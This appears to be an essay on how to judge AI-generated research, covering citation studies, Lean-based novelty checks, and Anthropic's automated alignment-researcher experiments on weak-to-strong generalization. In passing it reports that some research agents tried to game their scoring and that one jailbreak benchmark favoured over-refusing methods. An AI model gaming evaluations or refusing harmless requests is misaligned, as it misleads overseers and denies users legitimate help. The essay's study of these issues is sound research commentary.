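Experts can respond within days, but there is little evidence that reviewers' scores predict a paper's influence. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) followed papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and counted their citations seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers also rated potential impact separately, and the correlation between those ratings and citations was 0.16. For rejected papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22.

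*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found much the same at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The correlation between scores and citation rates was 0.46 across all papers but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected papers. The study attributes most of the overall correlation to the exposure that accepted papers receive. Splitting the papers into groups also lowers the correlation, because scores vary less within each group.

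The best predictor at NeurIPS was how confident reviewers were in their assessments, with a correlation of 0.25. The study attributes this to clear writing, which makes reviewers more confident and papers easier to cite. If so, AI may have made this signal less useful, since it can make almost any paper read smoothly. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI assistance, but less likely if they were written with it.

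These results are discouraging, but they come from routine reviews of ordinary papers, and they rely on citation counts to measure reviewers' accuracy, even though a consolidating paper can also collect thousands of citations. Nobody can yet run the equivalent test on specialists' judgments of AI proofs, because the most important proofs are only months old.

An AI system might predict citations better than reviewers do. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to give papers ratings that predict their later citations. On 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected but other venues later published, its ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with citations. For the 218 papers that first appeared after June 2024, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.39 for human reviewers.

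That is a large improvement, but the test used papers whose citation counts were already known, and the most recent ones had had little time to collect citations. One of the comparisons with reviewers is also puzzling. The study reports a correlation of 0.49 between reviewers' ratings and citations, yet among the 1,000 most-cited papers, the average rating was 5.3 for the top tenth and 5.1 for the bottom tenth. Even if the model is accurate, it learned which papers people cite. An agent that could consult the model while writing might learn to produce papers that the model rates highly, which would make its ratings less informative.

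Early reuse is better evidence than a rating, because someone has already done something with the result. Soon after the unit-distance disproof appeared, mathematicians applied related techniques to a different conjecture. Some quick follow-up is less informative, though. In July, as Porto recounts, families of higher-dimensional counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture circulated within days of the first counterexample. The first one extends immediately to higher dimensions, so some of this work may only have filled in the remaining cases. Agents also make it easy to try a new method on many problems. We should therefore give more weight to one success on a different kind of problem than to ten variations on the original.

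### Checking novelty automatically

Software can search for earlier versions of a result within hours. Porto's system, AViD Journal, takes a mathematics paper, translates its statements into Lean, and tests them in three ways:

1. It searches Lean's main library and two indexes of published mathematics, which hold 9.2 million and 8.07 million statements, for the same result.
2. It checks whether Lean's automatic methods can prove the statement in seconds, which would suggest that the result is trivial.
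3. It compares the proof with an existing one by the earlier results that each uses. If A and B are the two sets of results, the distance between the proofs is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two proofs each use 10 results and share 5 of them, the distance is 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67. A distance of zero means they use exactly the same results, though they might combine them differently.

Porto tried the system on papers whose authors had withdrawn them for duplicating earlier work. The trial covered only the statements, so it did not test the third comparison. It also revealed two problems that a better search method wouldn't solve. A Lean file can compile even if it doesn't match the meaning of the original statement, and the indexes often lack the earlier work that the withdrawn papers duplicated. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat the test, because arXiv deletes the source files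 of withdrawn papers.

Language models can also judge novelty without formal proofs. Jenne and colleagues had models classify the counterexamples that passed a correctness check. In the first two attempts, the models classified about 60% as objects on a specialist's standard list of things to try. These classifications are useful for sorting, but each came from the same model that produced the counterexample. *PRISM* (2026), which compares AI and human reviewers, found that AI reviewers' claims about novelty were often well supported by the literature. It cautions that AI reviewers may still disagree with human reviewers about what is novel.

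A novelty check is more useful for ruling results out than for finding the ones that open a field. If it finds the same theorem in a paper from 1975, the new proof would have to be important for some other reason. If it finds nothing, the theorem may be new, or the index may lack the paper that contains it. Porto expects gaps in the indexes to matter less when several groups announce related results at once, because all the papers are recent and public. A check could then quickly show which group posted a result first, but people would still have to find out whether anyone can use the result.

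## What the methods say about automated alignment research

Mathematicians can usually check that a machine-written proof is correct before judging its value. Alignment researchers have no proof checker and far fewer machine-written results. One of the most closely documented results comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine AI agents worked on the weak-teacher problem. To judge what the agents contributed, we first need to know what people had given them.

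### A question and a measure from 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the weak-teacher problem, in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and record its accuracy. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included, and record its accuracy.
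3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers and treat its accuracy as the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

With the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, as in the earlier example, a student at 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20, or 0.23. A student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one at 58%, which is worse than its teacher, has a PGR of −0.10.

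Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. The share rose to nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for making confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the weaker model's answers. In predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

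The technique behind the 80% closely resembles one from 2004, so the 2023 paper also recombined known ideas. Other researchers took up its question and its measure. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) calculated PGR for image-recognition models and found that it fell as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved bounds on the student's errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the three steps and named other groups that had adopted them. We would expect this kind of uptake from a field-opening contribution.

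### Nine agents and one number

Wen and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, tested agents on the chat-preference task, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers on the team first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, and each could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

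The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 doesn't measure how much better the agents are than people at inventing methods. The two researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents started with working versions of those methods and were free to replace them. The agents could also submit any number of times, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts at the same test questions and probably slightly overstates the method's performance.

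In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent a different short, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or changing how much weight each training example gets. Agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. Each condition had a single team of nine agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

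To track how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If seven of them work on self-training and the other two on one other family each, it is about 1 bit, and if all nine work on self-training, it is zero. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, self-training above all. With them, the ideas stayed varied.

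More detailed guidance made the results worse. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of them were again about self-training, and others sounded principled but failed in practice. A fixed workflow also hurt the results, because it led agents to carry out an idea in full before testing the assumption behind it. The useful human input was only a few words per agent, which set the research directions.

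Wen and colleagues next tested two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

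The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, but the 0.5-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this failure its headline. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model. They suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, by asking it only to choose between A and B. Anthropic also concedes that, more generally, agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

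### What the agents' methods were made of

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail:

| Method | PGR | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | Find a pattern in the student's internal activity that seems to track truth, and give more weight to examples where it agrees with the teacher. Then adjust the student by trial and error until it answers confidently and consistently. |
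| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Estimate how often the teacher errs on each type of example, and correct its labels accordingly. |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Train only on the half of the teacher's labels that best fit how the student already represents the examples. |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Train on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them. |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Trust labels more on examples that a trial run shows the student can learn from. |

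EM Posterior, the method that went to production, is the easiest to follow:

1. Show the untrained student each pair of replies several times, with different wordings and in both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each example from its confidence, the student's average preference, how stable that preference is, and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's preference using Bayes' rule, and train the student on the resulting probabilities.
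4. Use the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and repeat.

Suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that reply A is better, but the teacher picks B. On similar examples, the teacher picks B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that B is better is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

The corrected label slightly favors A, although the teacher chose B. If the teacher wrongly picked B only 10% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.77, and the corrected label would favor B.

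Every part of this method is familiar to statisticians. The "EM" in its name stands for expectation–maximization, a decades-old procedure that alternates between two such estimates, and Burns and colleagues had already listed noise modelling among the common ways of learning from unreliable labels. The agent's contribution was to combine these parts and use the student's own preferences as the starting estimate.

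Overlap Density is a harder case, because Wen and colleagues single it out as "alien". It scores each of the teacher's labels on whether a simple classifier can predict it from the student's internal representation of the example, whether similar examples have the same label, whether there are many such examples, and whether the teacher was moderately uncertain. It then adds up the scores and discards the lower half of the examples. The combination is unusual, but the classifier, the comparison with similar examples and the filtering are standard tools. The name isn't new either. In 2024 Changho Shin, John Cooper and Frederic Sala used "overlap density" for the share of a dataset's examples that contain both patterns a weak model can learn and patterns only a stronger one can. They proposed seeking out such data for weak-to-strong training.

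Both methods therefore look like recombinations within a line of work that people had started. Neither changes the question or the measure.

### Ten known failures in August

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved on from the weak-teacher problem and had agents correct ten failures seen in current models. These include deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared literature survey and proposed training methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor.

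A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the distance it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the distance on three benchmarks has a geometric mean of zero, although its ordinary average is 40%, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult benchmark.

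For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In both the April and August experiments, some agents tried to game the scoring, and the experimenters excluded the attempts they caught.

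Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need people to choose their direction. The agents started from one of the human-written ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the early proposals more varied, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

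This may not contradict the April experiment, in which different starting directions helped a great deal, because those directions were vague and specific ideas did badly there too. The August agents also began with a survey of published methods, which may have made one more suggestion redundant. Because every run used such a survey, the comparison shows only that one extra idea made little difference to agents who had already read many, not that human ideas are unnecessary.

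The agents stayed close to what they had read. For sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a 2023 paper. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both, at their core, trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agent cleverly refined this existing approach by adding pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model then had to learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict whatever it was told.

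The last test resembled production more closely than most of the study. Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is better than April's, but the score came from the same kind of audit that the agent had been optimizing for.

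### The April result under the four methods

A disruption score for the April result would be meaningless now. The result is eight months old, far short of a five-year citation window, and citation databases often miss blog posts, where much alignment research appears. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for example, cites the April work as a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. If a database created a record for the post without its references, the first citation would give it the maximum score. If the record were complete, two of the early papers that cite the post would count as consolidating it, because they also cite the 2023 paper. The many other papers that cite only the 2023 paper would then pull the score towards zero.

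Specialists can tell us more, and sooner, by comparing the agents' methods with earlier ones. That comparison suggests that the methods consolidate existing work. In *Import AI 454*, Clark calls the experiment a very early sign that AI research could be automated, and thinks the real question is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively. He co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he doesn't claim that the agents have already done this.

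Experts are much less reliable when they have to predict what will matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude. To get preferences that other researchers would share, they had participants discuss disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only judgements held with strong confidence. Even on the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, they estimate that researchers agree with the recorded preference only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Agreement would presumably be lower on ordinary pairs. Nobody had yet carried out the proposals.

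Prizes and prices are the least informative methods for judging the April result. The $18,000 is only the cost of producing the answer. If someone offered a prize for a higher PGR today, an entrant could win it by paying for five days of agents' work, so the size of the prize would mostly reflect the price of computing. A later payment for methods that other laboratories adopt would be more informative, though on present evidence the agents' methods would earn little.

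The last method is to look for reuse, as in Bloom's question about whether a method solves other problems. The tests in mathematics and coding count in the agents' favour, but the same team ran them, and the tasks were similar to the original. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which comes from outside the team, uses the April research environment and instructions to study persuasion, deception and coercion between agents. It doesn't study the quality of the agents' research and gives them stored scores, so it needed the environment that people had built but not the training methods that agents had found in it. The August study reused the general set-up of parallel agents with a shared forum, but two of its three authors had worked on the April experiment.

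It therefore makes sense to judge the agents' methods separately from the experiment. The methods extend work that began in 2023, and so far they are consolidating contributions. The experiment gave researchers a new subject, the behaviour of teams of research agents, and its environment is public. It may turn out to have opened a field, but the credit would go to the people who designed it. Citation counts can't be used to separate the methods from the experiment, because papers about the agents' behaviour and papers that use their methods would cite the same post.

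### Looking for a question that came from an AI system

The evidence would be stronger if other researchers had taken up an alignment question or measure proposed by an AI system, but no clear case has appeared so far. The closest example comes from machine learning more generally. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that The AI Scientist, a system that wrote hundreds of papers in a week, proposed a research idea that a human researcher later pursued and published independently. The idea was worth pursuing, but the researcher did not get it from the system.

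People still supply most of the measures that agents work on. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), for instance, gives agents 20 tasks in which they search more than 131,000 features (patterns of activity inside a language model) for ones that represent particular concepts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how agents and people create benchmarks together and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with the idea. This is direct evidence about the kind of work we are looking for, but it comes from one study, and agents are improving quickly.

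### Mistakes that nobody corrects in time

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment research is harder to judge than most science. Some research tasks are "crisp", meaning experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a proof. Others are "fuzzy", such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. This isn't true of every fuzzy task, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one.

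Many sciences have had such tasks and still made progress, because later work exposed the mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process. If people wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the error, which could be catastrophic.

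They also expect mistakes in machine-written research to be harder to catch. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Large numbers of results also make it more likely that people will treat errors as independent when they aren't. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, or 500 million times as high.

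This argument weakens reuse as evidence, although reuse was the most convincing of the four methods in mathematics. Checking a proof that depends on a false lemma exposes the error, but hundreds of follow-up papers can use a flawed measure of alignment and all report real improvements on it.

PGR itself could be such a measure. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting human behaviour, and may copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. They add that today's models learned from text written by people, which may make human-level abilities unusually easy to draw out. If either difference matters, a method with a PGR near 1 might fail when the student is smarter than people. The 2023 paper opened a line of research, but we can't judge from its uptake whether that research will help anyone supervise such a system.

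### Research that works and research that people praise

Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes two ways of judging research. The first, "direct evaluation", is to check whether the research works. A method for calculating orbits, for example, is good if it predicts where satellites will be. Nobody has yet aligned a system much smarter than people, so calling alignment research good means predicting that it will help, which Ruby calls "eigen-evaluation".

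The second name refers to the mathematics behind systems like PageRank, in which a web page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, researchers become respected when others approve of their work, and respected researchers have more influence over which work counts as good. Ruby considers this reasonable where nothing better is available, but worries that it can decay into a measure of popularity. It also puts newcomers with unusual ideas at a disadvantage, and field-opening ideas are likely to be unusual. Someone with a new way of thinking about alignment has to persuade the doubters, and can't prove them wrong by demonstration as the builder of a flying machine can by flying it.

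A commenter on *How do we know that good research is good* objected that people can agree without deferring to one another. If everyone works out 67 × 23, most will get the same answer, and anyone who doesn't can ask for the reasoning. The commenter thinks alignment research should work like this and considers relying on reputation a failure. Ruby doubted that the example extends to anything as hard as alignment, but granted that relying on reputation may be at least partly a failure.

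The April result needs both kinds of evaluation. Anyone with the code can check whether a method trains the 4-billion-parameter student well. We have to rely on argument to judge whether that student is a good model of a superhuman system, and for now our answer depends on which researchers we find convincing.

### Whether better measures are the answer

Those more optimistic about automation reply that people should focus on building measures. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimize. Chen and colleagues add that benchmarks avoid part of the problem that worries the Security Institute, because a score fixed in advance, rather than a reviewer's impression, determines whether a method worked. frmsaul wants the alignment community to build many more benchmarks so that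 safety research can speed up as quickly as capabilities research.

The August study contains good evidence that the choice of measure matters. In one test, agents trying to raise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks, they closed 2.0% and −11.9%. In a test with a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the distance, compared with 28.6% for those that didn't. Without a separate check for needless refusals, the search would have favoured a less useful model. The agents were equally capable in every case, so the choice of benchmarks and checks determined whether their work amounted to progress.

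If so, much of the field-opening work in alignment now consists of designing measures, as it did in 2023. But this reply doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, because deciding how to measure alignment is one of the fuzzy tasks they have in mind. They warn that any hidden flaw in a measure that agents design would spread to all the research that relies on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

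Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of research taste by trying a very large number of ideas. This is plausible when a score can be used to identify the good ones, as it was for the 1,601 methods in the August study, but there would be no such score for a thousand proposed measures. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to assess fuzzier work, such as planning a research project, but those methods would have to keep working on data very different from the data agents used to find them.

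We may be able to test agents' judgement without waiting for a scoring rule. Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. We could extend this to research questions by asking an agent which recent proposals other researchers will take up and checking its answers a few years later. A good record would give us some reason to take the agent's own questions seriously before anyone had worked on them. But it would only show that the agent can predict what researchers find useful, and researchers could be wrong about what makes AI systems safe.
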